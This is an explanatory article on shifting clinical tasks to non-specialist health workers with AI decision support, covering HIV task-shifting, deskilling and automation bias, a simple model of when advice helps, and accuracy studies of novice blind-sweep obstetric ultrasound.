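# Task-shifting to non-specialist clinicians with AI support: benefits, skill loss and oversight

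## What task-shifting is and where decision support enters

Task-shifting means moving specific clinical tasks from highly trained health workers to workers with shorter training, such as from specialists to general practitioners, from doctors to nurses, or from nurses to community health workers. Many writers call it task-sharing when both groups keep doing the work together. Health systems use task-shifting mostly where doctors are scarce. For example, a nurse might start a patient on HIV medicines, or a villager with a few months' training might test a child for malaria.

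Decision support is software that advises a health worker on a particular patient's diagnosis, tests, treatment or referral. Older versions follow fixed rules, while newer ones use artificial intelligence to interpret images or comment on a clinician's notes. Supporters hope the newer tools will let workers with less training do more, safely. Critics fear that these workers will follow wrong advice, lose skills or never build them.

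The usual definition of task-shifting comes from guidelines that the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's HIV programme UNAIDS and the US government's AIDS relief plan PEPFAR launched at a conference in Addis Ababa in January 2008. AIDS Data Hub's *Task Shifting* (2007), a summary of the guidelines, describes a "rational redistribution of tasks" in which specific tasks move, where appropriate, to people with shorter training and fewer qualifications. UNAIDS (2008), announcing the conference, said the purpose was to free doctors' and nurses' time and expand the workforce quickly. The expansion is quick because less-qualified workers take less time to train. According to Scoop's *Massive global health worker shortage targeted at UN-sponsored meeting*, a community health worker needs between a few months and a year of training, a nurse three or four years and a doctor up to eight.

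The guidelines call for supervision and certification, and describe four groups whose work can expand. In *Trends in task shifting in HIV treatment in Africa*, Crowley and Mayers (2015) list these groups: clinicians who are not physicians, nurses and midwives, lay or community health workers, and patients who manage part of their own care. They also point out that the choice of word affects who is responsible for the result. "Substitution" usually means that a nurse takes over the doctor's role, while "delegation" and "sharing" imply that the person who hands over the task remains responsible.

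### From barefoot doctors to HIV clinics

Task-shifting is much older than its name. *A systematic review of task-shifting for HIV treatment and care in Africa* (Callaghan, Ford and Schneider, 2010) mentions the *officiers de santé* of nineteenth-century France, an official class of health workers below physicians, and the barefoot doctors whom China deployed nationwide in the mid-twentieth century. Clinicians without a medical degree had also long filled various posts in Africa.

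HIV made task-shifting a matter of international policy. Antiretroviral treatment suppresses the virus only while the patient keeps taking it, so each new patient adds lifelong work for a clinic, and programmes built around hospitals and doctors could not grow fast enough. In 2004 WHO recommended training nurses and clinical aides to give primary care for HIV. The 2008 guidelines extended and formalised this approach. In Lusikisiki, a rural part of South Africa, a programme using task-shifting made treatment available across the district within two years. One modelling study estimated that if nurses in Rwanda started patients on treatment, doctors' HIV workload would fall by 78%.

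The clinical results were mostly good, but the evidence was thin. Of the 25 original studies that Callaghan and colleagues reviewed, 11 compared task-shifting with an alternative and only two were randomised. One of the two assigned 812 patients in Johannesburg and Cape Town to nurses or doctors, and the nurses' patients did no worse in viral suppression, adherence, drug toxicity or deaths. In a blinded comparison in the Democratic Republic of Congo, nurses and doctors agreed on 95% of decisions about starting treatment.

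Other findings were less favourable. When expert clinicians in Mozambique checked the work of mid-level providers, they found errors in antiretroviral management in more than 40% of cases, and the errors correlated with the time since the provider's original training. In one Malawian study, community health workers did worse than clinicians at identifying patients eligible for treatment. The successful programmes had also invested in thorough training and continuing support, which ordinary services often cannot offer. Crowley and Mayers cite a South African study in which only 60% of nurses passed an open-book test after classroom training. Of those who failed, 62% said they were starting patients on treatment.

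Some critics objected to task-shifting altogether. Callaghan and colleagues report the complaint that it had become a "bandwagon" and that its supporters were promoting it at the expense of existing staff who were leaving because of low pay and poor conditions. Others accepted that it could work for HIV but worried that new HIV duties would crowd out nurses' other work.

None of these programmes relied on AI. So if a nurse with a new AI tool handles a shifted task well, training and a mentor might have been enough without the tool.

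### Too few workers, and poor care from those there are

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, their report of a Kenyan trial, that the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9. That average has risen from 3.3 in 2013, according to the OECD's *Doctors (overall number and distribution)*. The gap can be wider for specialists. Nigeria has roughly one pathologist for every 500,000 people, while the world average is one for every 25,000, according to Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI* (2026).

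The mix of health workers differs between countries as much as the number does. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) groups countries by a development index. The least developed group has 3.8 doctors and 9.9 community health workers per 10,000 people, while the most developed has 33.7 doctors and 0.4 community health workers. Much task-shifting has therefore already happened in the least developed countries, or at least the workers who could take on the tasks are in place. But nurses are also scarce. The paper estimates that a moderate standard of health coverage worldwide would take another 7.1 million doctors and 23.9 million nurses and midwives, so moving doctors' work to nurses may just worsen the nursing shortage.

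The shortage also reflects a lack of money or posts to employ people who are already trained, a problem that software does not address. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) reports that the African region has 46% of the health workers it needs, yet 943,000 trained health workers there had no job in 2024. Down To Earth's *Africa adopts plan to add 3 million health workers by 2035* reports that African health ministers have since adopted a plan to educate, employ and retain at least three million more workers by 2035.

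The other half of the problem is the quality of the care that patients do get. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 8.6 million deaths a year associated with inadequate access to good care in 137 low- and middle-income countries, mostly among people who had sought care. (Two of the paper's four authors work for the Gates Foundation.) Agweyu and colleagues report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in these countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. According to WHO, health workers in Africa correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and treat 40% of those appropriately, so only about one patient in four gets both the right diagnosis and the right treatment. Better advice to existing health workers could therefore matter a good deal even if none of them took on new tasks.

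Rich countries have a milder shortage, and it is mainly geographic. The OECD's *Physical access to services* reports that, across 18 OECD countries in 2023, there were 5.0 doctors per 1,000 people in metropolitan areas and 3.2 in remote ones; in Lithuania the figures were 6.6 and 2. Across 14 countries, 17% of rural people had to drive more than 45 minutes to the nearest hospital. A general practitioner in such a place may have to judge a skin lesion or an eye photograph that a city colleague would refer to a nearby specialist.

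### Who takes on the work

"Non-specialist" is a relative term for a worker without specialist training in the task at hand. A general practitioner with a full medical degree is a non-specialist when reading a retinal scan, and so are nurses and midwives when they prescribe drugs that only doctors used to prescribe or start performing ultrasound scans.

Clinical officers have a role between those of nurses and doctors. In Kenya they complete a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, then diagnose and treat patients independently, often with no senior colleague to ask. Other countries call similar workers health officers or physician assistants; Crowley and Mayers count 25 countries in sub-Saharan Africa with this kind of cadre. Nigeria's community health extension workers also hold a three-year diploma, but their title is easily confused with "community health worker", which usually means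 a lay worker.

Lay workers have no professional qualification but learn particular jobs, such as counselling patients, visiting homes or supporting people on treatment. They usually live in the communities they serve. In 2004 South Africa had an estimated 40,000 lay workers, nearly as many as the professional nurses in its public sector, and in Malawi they have made up 30% of the health workforce. In Malawi and Kenya their work is mostly prevention and health promotion, but it increasingly includes treatment.

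### What each kind of tool takes over

Suppose a woman about 32 weeks pregnant comes to a rural health centre with a fever and a headache. A nurse sees her, and the nearest doctor is two hours away. Three kinds of software could play a part in this visit.

The nurse begins with a fever protocol on her phone. It prompts her to ask about convulsions and bleeding, then to do a malaria test, and when she enters a positive result it displays a drug and a dose. This is rule-based support. People wrote every branch in advance from a clinical guideline, and the program uses no machine learning. The nurse does not have to remember the guideline or the order of its steps, but she still has to examine the patient and enter the findings correctly.

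A rule can be simple enough to fit on paper. One Malawian programme in the review by Callaghan and colleagues gave lay workers a symptom checklist to pick out adults who might need HIV treatment. The checklist missed few people, catching 91.8% of those who were eligible. But it correctly ruled out only 28% of those who were not, so it saved clinicians little time. Agweyu and colleagues list rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with the way clinics work as problems with digital versions, and Brey and colleagues judge the average gains modest. In the nurse's case, the protocol deals with fever, and no branch of it responds to the blood pressure of 150/100 that she has measured and typed into the record.

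Next she scans the baby. Ordinary ultrasound takes practice, both to find the right view and to interpret it. Scan guidance shows the user where to move the probe, and image analysis then interprets the picture, for example to estimate the age of the pregnancy or to find which way the baby is lying. Image analysis can also be used without scan guidance, as when software interprets an X-ray that a technician took in the usual way. Global Voices describes tools of this sort in Uganda, where Makerere University's AI Health Lab and its partners use them so that non-specialists, including community health workers, can capture and interpret basic fetal images. Here the software supplies a skill that the worker may not have at all, which makes it powerful but also makes its answer hard to check, since checking would take the same skill.

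Then the nurse writes in her note that the patient has malaria, should take tablets and should come back in three days. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, processes the whole note and returns comments in ordinary sentences. They warn that a headache with this blood pressure late in pregnancy could mean pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition, and that the plan includes neither a urine test nor a referral. Language-model support thus takes the place of a senior colleague who checks a junior's work. However, it relies on what the nurse recorded. If she had never taken the blood pressure, the model could at most have prompted her to measure it.

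Two working systems differ in when the health worker receives advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, which the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi use to catch possible errors in notes and decisions. It runs automatically while the clinical officer fills in the electronic record, and the officer may accept, change or ignore its comments. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless et al., 2026) reports on a study in two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where the health worker drafted a complete care plan, received the model's feedback and could then revise the plan. The Nigerian sequence makes the worker commit to a judgement before seeing any advice. It also leaves a record of what the worker would have done alone, which is useful for research.

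Language models handle free text and odd combinations of symptoms better than decision trees. But they can invent things, and most of their training data comes from rich countries' health systems, so their advice may not suit local diseases or the drugs available locally. Brey and colleagues want hybrids that use a language model as the interface and guideline-based rules underneath.

### Words for what can go wrong

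All of these tools make mistakes, and researchers use separate terms for the effects these mistakes may have on the worker. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, the nurse may feel the baby's head high up under the ribs but record a head-down position because the scanner reported one.

Overreliance is the broader habit of accepting advice more often than its accuracy warrants. A clinical officer who accepts every change suggested by a tool that is right four times in five overrelies on it, even in a week when all the changes happen to be good. A count of accepted suggestions does not reveal overreliance, because it matters which ones the worker accepts. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of African primary care, found that clinicians' uptake differed between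 harmful and beneficial advice.

The remaining terms concern skill over months and years. Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a tool takes over the task. For example, a midwife who used to measure a fetus on the screen by hand may find after two years of automatic measurement that she no longer can. Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because a tool did the task during training. A nursing student who has only used a self-reading probe may never learn to find the baby's position with her hands. Mis-skilling is learning a tool's errors as if they were correct practice. A clinical officer whose software keeps suggesting antibiotics for colds may come to believe that colds need antibiotics, and prescribe them even when the system is down.

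Agweyu and colleagues suggest that long-term reliance on automated reasoning may erode clinicians' skills, and call for research into designs that build skill instead.

### Better at an old task, or fit for a new one

Arguments about these tools often confuse the question of whether support helps a worker do an existing task better with the question of whether it makes it safe to give that worker a new task. Both questions arise in the pregnant woman's visit. The nurse's job already includes treating malaria, and the protocol may help her do it better. Scanning would be a new task for her, and no one would consider asking her to do it without the software.

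In its guideline on digital health, WHO (2019) recommends decision support on mobile devices for tasks "already defined within the scope of practice" of the health worker, meaning tasks the rules already allow that cadre to perform. WHO also lists the chance to take on tasks that used to belong to higher-level staff as one factor that may make digital tools acceptable to health workers, but its recommendation does not extend to new tasks.

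A study of whether a tool helps workers with a task they already do will usually not show whether other workers could take over that task, because the two questions need different comparisons. To answer the first, researchers compare similar workers with and without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues did this with 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics, all of whom were already treating patients on their own. A health ministry could not learn from that design whether nurses with the same tool could replace the clinical officers.

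When a task is new to nurses, a study has to compare them with whoever does it now, as the South African trial compared nurses with doctors. Sometimes nobody does it. Crowley and Mayers stress that many patients in task-shifting programmes would otherwise have had no treatment. For such patients, a nurse with a scanner could fall well short of a doctor's standard and still be a clear improvement, but the same performance would count against the change in a town with a good hospital. To attribute a benefit to the tool, a study would also need some nurses who do the new task without it.

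The consequences of a breakdown also differ. A clinical officer can keep working if the language model goes offline, though perhaps with slightly weaker skills than before, but a nurse who never learned to scan without the software has to stop scanning when it fails.

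## The arguments, and a simple model of when support helps

### Autor's case for spreading expertise

The labour economist David Autor thinks AI could equip workers for new tasks as well as make them better at their old ones. In his essay *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), he argues that earlier computers made information abundant, which mostly helped people who make decisions, who were already highly trained. Computers therefore raised the value of doctors and lawyers while replacing clerks and other workers whose jobs consisted of following rules. Autor thinks AI could reverse this because it learns from examples as well as written rules, so it can support the kind of judgement that professionals otherwise acquire over years of supervised practice. With its guidance, a larger group of workers could make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors. He presents this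 as something societies could achieve, not as a forecast.

Autor's main example, nurse practitioners in the United States, involves no AI. They are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients, interpret tests and prescribe drugs, which only physicians used to do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor gives most of the credit to institutions. In the early 1960s a group of nurses and doctors noticed a growing shortage of primary care physicians. Creating the occupation took training programmes, a certification system and a long fight with the American Medical Association over what nurses may do. Electronic records later helped nurse practitioners make better decisions, and Autor suggests that AI could widen their scope further.

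The argument holds only if the worker already has a foundation of training and experience. Without it, Autor writes, AI is a "structural hazard". An experienced medical worker could plausibly learn to use a new type of catheter with AI guidance. An untrained adult might manage it by following a video, until something unexpected happened.

He does not say how much foundation is enough, which is the difficult question for task-shifting. Nurse practitioners have far more training than clinical officers, let alone community health workers, so their success is weak evidence about what a lay worker could safely do.

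The experiments Autor cites do not settle this either. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a task about 56% faster. In another experiment, the weakest writers using ChatGPT became about as good as the median writer without it, and new customer-service agents with AI took three months to reach a level that otherwise took ten. But these people were using AI for familiar kinds of work, and a bad paragraph is usually easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis. In the one medical experiment, radiologists did not diagnose better with AI, although its predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the radiologists. They often overrode the AI when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain. Autor concludes that they needed training in how to use it. That may be right, but radiologists have about as strong a foundation as anyone, so a foundation is evidently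 not enough.

### When the alternative is no care

Supporters in global health argue mainly from the shortage of care. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, writes that the choice in many poor countries is "between AI-assisted care and no care at all". He concludes that withholding AI will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment. Large organisations have made similar claims, such as the World Bank's vision of "a remote village accessing world-class healthcare thanks to AI diagnostics", quoted by McCoy and colleagues (2025), who call such language "techno-optimistic".

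The argument is right that a specialist is often the wrong comparison. A nurse whose scanner detects seven in ten of the babies who are lying feet-first is a great help where nobody else scans, even if a specialist would detect nine. But among patients who would otherwise get "no care", some recover, some buy medicine from a shop and some travel to a distant hospital. The woman with a headache and high blood pressure might have made the two-hour journey to a doctor if the nurse had said she couldn't help. If a tool wrongly reassures them both, the woman stays at home and is worse off than if the health centre had been closed.

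The benefit of AI support also depends on whether the patients would otherwise have gone without care. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million to bring AI to African primary care. The programme aims to reach 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*). Bill Gates justified it by a shortfall of nearly six million health workers in sub-Saharan Africa (The New Times, *Rwanda to benefit from Bill Gates 50m AI healthcare initiative*). Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, and WHO recommends four (Semafor, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). But Semafor also reports that the tools are meant to support existing staff, for example with transcription and paperwork. Most patients in a working clinic have already reached a health worker, so for them the fair comparison is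 the same worker without the tool. The access argument applies only to any extra patients the staff find time to see.

Chris Zielinski, commenting on Vota's article, asks what the staffing benefit is if a physician has to be present whenever someone uses AI. This is a difficulty for the access argument because AI support extends care most where there is the least supervision, and mistakes there are least likely to be noticed. Vota's main evidence is that AI alone diagnoses at least as well as doctors, which does not show how well a nurse with AI would do.

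### Skills without practice

*Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) argues that clinicians learn to diagnose by reasoning through many common cases without help, and that a tool that supplies the answer removes this practice. Clinicians then perform well with familiar prompts but badly when the prompts are missing or misleading, or when a case is atypical. El Tarhouny and Farghaly worry most about people early in their careers, who may never build the skill at all. The same worry applies to health workers with short training, who have to learn much of their medicine on the job.

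*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, is more optimistic about deskilling. It argues that the loss is visible, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass, and in principle simple to remedy, because teachers can bring back the practice. El Tarhouny and Farghaly themselves propose regular sessions without digital aids, and tools that ask learners to explain their reasoning. These remedies depend on somebody testing the worker without the tool. A teaching hospital can do that, but in a remote health centre the loss may go unnoticed until the tool fails. Looking for falling scores also cannot identify workers who never had the skill, because they have no earlier, higher score for comparison.

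Another reply is that some skills are not worth keeping. Autor mentions London's taxi drivers, who spent years memorising streets that anyone can now find with a navigation app. If a clinician loses a skill by relying on a tool, patients suffer only when the tool is absent or wrong, so the risk depends on how often that happens and how much skill the clinician has lost. There is little evidence on how much skill clinicians lose, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one contested colonoscopy study as the main field result.

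### Checking a machine that does the job better

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a harder problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but still leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The skills needed to take over fade without use, and the operator needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. Operators at the time relied on what they had learned by running plants by hand, experience that later generations would not have. Watching is also hard, because even a motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

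Bainbridge's most important point for task-shifting is that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human has no good basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept. She called such checking "an impossible task". In 2017 Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed her paper's influence in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* and judged that the problems remained.

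A nurse using a scanner that interprets its own images is in this position. She might reject an absurd estimate, such as 20 weeks for a woman who is plainly near term, but she would miss an error of four weeks. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Much the same could happen to a lay worker following a protocol on her phone.

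One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A nurse who did not think of pre-eclampsia can still understand a warning about it and test the woman's urine. She can check advice without a specialist's knowledge if it points to a further test, but not if it is only a number on a scanner.

Another option is to stop asking the worker to judge the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person decides when they disagree. They simulated this with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical, and compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Separate judgement was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed the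 second person, which would mean many telephone calls in a district with one doctor. The first worker must also have some ability to judge cases alone. In a task where people on their own were right only 51% of the time, separate judgement sometimes did worse than giving them advice with an explanation. The method is therefore better suited to a clinical officer treating ordinary patients than to a nurse who cannot read a scan.

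For the nurse with the scanner, the better reply is to accept Bainbridge's point and have specialists do the checking. She does not need to verify each reading if the software is, on average, better than anything else her patients could get. A hospital can measure the software's average accuracy by having specialists re-read a sample of her scans. The nurse then handles the probe, examines the patient and arranges the referral. This division of work is reasonable as long as the specialists actually re-read the sample.

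### A permanent lower tier

Other critics fear unfair, "economy class" medicine, in which richer patients keep their doctors and poorer patients get a nurse with software. If this arrangement works tolerably well, it also removes some of the pressure to train and employ doctors, even though supporters may describe it as a stopgap. Africa already has hundreds of thousands of trained health workers without jobs, and a finance ministry may well find a software licence cheaper than their salaries.

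Sandle (2026), in *AI and healthcare*, replies that the labels matter less than whether the technology brings high-quality expertise to more people. Vota makes the opposite argument, warning of "healthcare apartheid" if rich countries benefit from AI while poor ones go without. A separate tier is also hard to object to if its patients do equally well, and care from people with shorter training is not always worse. In South Africa, HIV patients treated by nurses did as well as those treated by doctors. The nurse practitioner role began as a response to a shortage and became permanent.

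These are good replies to the charge that AI-supported care is second-rate, at least where it improves on what patients have now, but they are weaker against the worry that it will become permanent. Patients could gain this year and still lose over twenty years if the tool becomes a reason never to create the missing posts. A trial lasting a few months cannot detect that. Researchers would need to compare hiring, budgets and referrals in the years after a tool arrives with those in similar districts that did not adopt it.

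### An illustrative model

Several of these disagreements depend on a few quantities that a short formula can connect. The numbers used here are made up for illustration and are not estimates for any real clinic. In this model, each patient has one right decision. The worker decides alone, then sees the tool's advice and either keeps the original decision or switches to the advice.

- p is the chance that the worker is right without help.
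- q is the chance that the advice is right when the worker is wrong.
- e is the chance that the advice is wrong when the worker is right.
- a is the chance that the worker switches from a wrong decision to right advice.
- b is the chance that the worker switches from a right decision to wrong advice.

The tool helps when it rescues a wrong decision and harms when it spoils a right one, so the gain in accuracy is

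gain = (1 − p)qa − peb.

If p = 0.6, q = 0.85, e = 0.15 and a = b = 0.4, a worker who sees 1,000 patients alone gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The advice is right for 340 of those 400, and the worker switches to the right answer in 136 of them. The advice is wrong for 90 of the 600, and the worker switches to the wrong answer in 36 of them. With the advice, the worker therefore gets 100 more patients right, which raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70.

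Now suppose the tool tends to be wrong on the same cases as the worker, perhaps because both do well on typical cases and badly on unusual ones. The table shows the effect of this overlap, and what happens if the worker's own accuracy later falls to 0.5 through lack of practice. In every row, a and b are 0.4.

| Situation | p | q | e | Tool's own accuracy | Gain | Accuracy with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
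| Unrelated errors | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.016 | 0.616 |
| Unrelated errors, after skill decay | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Shared blind spots, after skill decay | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

A tool that shares the worker's blind spots is still more accurate than the worker, 64% against 60%, but it helps with only 16 patients in 1,000. That gain would vanish if the worker were a third more likely to switch to wrong advice than to right advice. Better judgement about the advice would also help less with this tool. A worker who accepted all the right advice and none of the wrong would reach 76% accuracy, compared with 94% using a tool whose errors are unrelated to the worker's.

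When a and b are equal, the formula simplifies to a times the difference between the tool's accuracy and the worker's. A worker who cannot tell good advice from bad, and whose tool is right 85% of the time, would therefore do best to follow it always, scoring 0.85 instead of 0.70. The worker can beat the tool only if a is higher than b. Berger and colleagues, who use the same formula but assume that human and AI errors are independent, found that people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Those values would leave the gain in the table's first row almost unchanged, at 0.098, because people also rejected most of the right advice.

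Skill decay makes the tool's availability important. With the more accurate tool, a worker whose own accuracy has fallen to 0.5 reaches 0.64, but only 0.5 when the power or the network fails. Average accuracy exceeds the original 0.60 only if the tool works in more than about 71% of visits. With the tool that shares the worker's blind spots, accuracy is lower than before even if the tool never fails.

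Skill decay can also mislead researchers. If they switch the tool off for a random half of visits after a year, they will find a gain of 0.14 from using it, up from 0.10 at the start, because the workers have got worse without it. But the service is only 0.04 better than it was before the tool was introduced. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, mention an argument from related work that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity when skills erode or knowledge spreads between workers.

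### What the formula leaves out, and what to measure

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a missed case of pre-eclampsia is far worse than an unnecessary malaria test. In the first example, the tool corrected 136 wrong decisions and made 36 right ones wrong. If each new error did four times as much harm as each correction did good, the tool would do slightly more harm than good.

The formula also leaves out effort. Workers who expect a correction may examine patients less carefully, which lowers p during the visit and gives the tool poorer information. In a mathematical model by Aouad and colleagues, workers choose how hard to work, and effort builds skill. More help can then reduce long-run output, with no upper limit on the shortfall. They also show that improving a tool's answers without making it fail less often can lower output, because workers cut their effort too much. But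 p could rise if workers learn from the advice. The benefit to patients also depends on drug supply, since a correct decision helps little if the drug is out of stock.

The formula also fits some tools badly. A nurse who cannot read a scan has no decision of her own to keep or abandon, so she follows the software every time. Her accuracy is therefore the software's accuracy on the images she manages to take.

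To estimate the five quantities, researchers need to record the worker's decision before the advice, the advice and the final decision, and to get an independent judgement of which were right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four groups, according to whether the worker began right or wrong and then switched or stayed. Researchers cannot tell from a tool's score on test cases whether it fails on the same patients as the worker, and a count of accepted suggestions mixes a with b. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore defines the goal as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

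*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, they followed right advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%). They were more compliant with the second display but no better at judging the advice, and they made more correct decisions only because the AI was usually right. The health workers in the Nigerian clinics did not filter their model's advice well either.

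Measuring decay takes longer, because researchers would have to test the same workers without the tool before they start using it and again after months of use, alongside similar workers who never had it. They would also have to log how often the tool was unavailable. Where a new service reaches people who previously had no care, researchers would also need to follow patients in places without the service, because p describes a worker's decisions and these patients had no worker before the service began.

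## Accuracy studies of novices using AI-guided imaging

Accuracy studies measure how well image-reading software works when novices do the scanning. The novices scan patients, the software interprets the images, and researchers compare its answers with a trusted reference, such as a specialist's examination or a laboratory test. Much of the case for giving specialist tasks to workers with little training rests on these studies. Some of the most careful come from pregnancy care, where a method called the blind sweep lets people with a day's training estimate the age of a fetus about as well as a professional sonographer.

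### How a blind sweep works

Midwives and doctors use the age of a pregnancy to time screening tests, choose treatment when a baby is likely to come early and decide whether to induce labor. To estimate it, a sonographer ordinarily finds standard ultrasound views of the baby's head, abdomen and thigh bone, measures them and enters the measurements into a formula. Learning to do this takes months of supervised practice, according to Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues (2022) in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*.

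With a blind sweep, the user doesn't have to search for a particular view. *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age* (Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that runs on a tablet with a handheld probe. The user measures and enters the height of the womb, and the software calculates how many sweeps it needs. An animation shows where to move the probe. The user then spreads gel on the woman's abdomen and draws the probe along each path for ten seconds, without seeing any ultrasound picture. If a sweep is too poor to use, the software makes the user repeat it.

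Gomes and colleagues trained a neural network on ultrasound videos from pregnancies of known age. The network estimates age in days directly from the video, without taking the measurements of the baby that a sonographer would use. It makes a separate estimate for each stretch of video, along with a measure of its confidence, and combines them into one answer. A second network estimates the probability that the baby is lying in a position other than head-down, which raises the risk of injury or death at birth. Both networks run on a phone without an internet connection.

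The position estimate probably depends more than the age estimate on the user following the path correctly. According to Global Health Labs' *AI-enabled obstetric ultrasound (OBUS)* (2025), a developer's slide presentation, its age model does not use the order of the video frames, while its position model requires it. A head looks much the same wherever it lies, so the position model presumably relies on when the head appears during the sweep. A user who moved the probe in the wrong direction might get a good age estimate but the wrong position.

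Gomes and colleagues found that networks trained only on sonographers' ultrasound sweeps also worked well on sweeps by novices, in this case Zambian midwives with eight hours of training. Among 189 women late in pregnancy, the software identified all 21 babies who were not head-down and raised a false alarm for about 5% of the others. With only 21 such cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 84%.

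### Results from Lusaka, Chapel Hill, Chicago and Nairobi

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes an early attempt in Wolisso, Ethiopia, where health workers with minimal training made the sweeps and software measured the baby's head. In a larger, later study, Stringer and colleagues enrolled 400 women early in pregnancy in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Sonographers first dated each pregnancy with an early internal scan, which served as the true age. The women returned at randomly chosen times, and at each visit a novice with one day's training did the blind sweeps before a sonographer measured the baby on an expensive machine. Neither knew the true age. The software also hid its estimate, so nobody could redo a scan because the answer looked odd.

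Between 14 and 27 weeks, the novices' estimates were wrong by 3.2 days on average and the sonographers' by 3.0. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a difference of up to two days as equivalent. About 91% of the novices' estimates were within a week of the true age, compared with 92.5% of the sonographers'. Each method was wrong by more than two weeks for one woman.

Clinics without a sonographer have to rely on cruder methods. Estimates of gestational age from the woman's last period were wrong by 7.4 days on average, and estimates from the height of the womb by 7.1 days. The average error of novices using the tool was less than half as large.

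The tool is less accurate later in pregnancy. From 28 to 36 weeks, its average error was 6.1 days, compared with 7.1 for the sonographers. After 37 weeks, its average error was 11.5 days, compared with 9.1 for the sonographers, and Stringer and colleagues advise against using it that late. This limit affects few first visits, since 97% of Zambian women in an earlier study had come for care by 36 weeks.

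The study also excluded some of the patients who most need a good scan: women carrying twins, women with severe obesity and women whose baby had a known major abnormality. Its design could not show how the tool performs in women with diabetes or high blood pressure. A nurse scanning at 32 weeks could expect an average error of about six days for a patient like the women in the study, but there is no good evidence that this figure applies to a patient with a blood pressure of 150/100.

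A Google team led by Angelica Willis published a similar study in July 2026, summarised in AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*. Among 385 women in Chicago and Nairobi, the software's estimates of gestational age were wrong by 4.2 days on average, compared with 4.5 days for the standard clinical assessment. The team had adjusted its model using scans from 120 other women in Chicago, so Nairobi was the harder test, but the error there was only slightly larger, at 4.3 days compared with 4.1 in Chicago.

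The software rejected fewer sweeps from the novices who had more training. It rejected 7.9% in Chicago, where novices had a handout, spoken instructions and a short demonstration, and 1.8% in Nairobi, where the team gave them six hours of hands-on practice. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the cities differed in other ways too. The average error is precise because it comes from hundreds of patients, but there were only five novices, two in Chicago and three in Nairobi. They reveal little about how much ordinary nurses would vary, or how carefully nurses would still follow the paths a year later with nobody watching.

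Schott, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *The application of artificial intelligence in blind ultrasound sweep diagnostics*, reviewed 14 papers and found that estimates of gestational age were typically off by three to five days in mid-pregnancy and were less accurate near the end. Newer models may not need the probe to follow a fixed path. Benson, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, trained a model on images from Australia, India and the United Kingdom to estimate age from any ultrasound image of the fetus. Its average error was 1.7 days at 14 to 18 weeks. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a planned study in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa of a GE device whose software was trained on images from the same three countries. The investigators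 estimate that between just under half and three-quarters of the women there will not have had an ordinary ultrasound.

### Guidance while scanning

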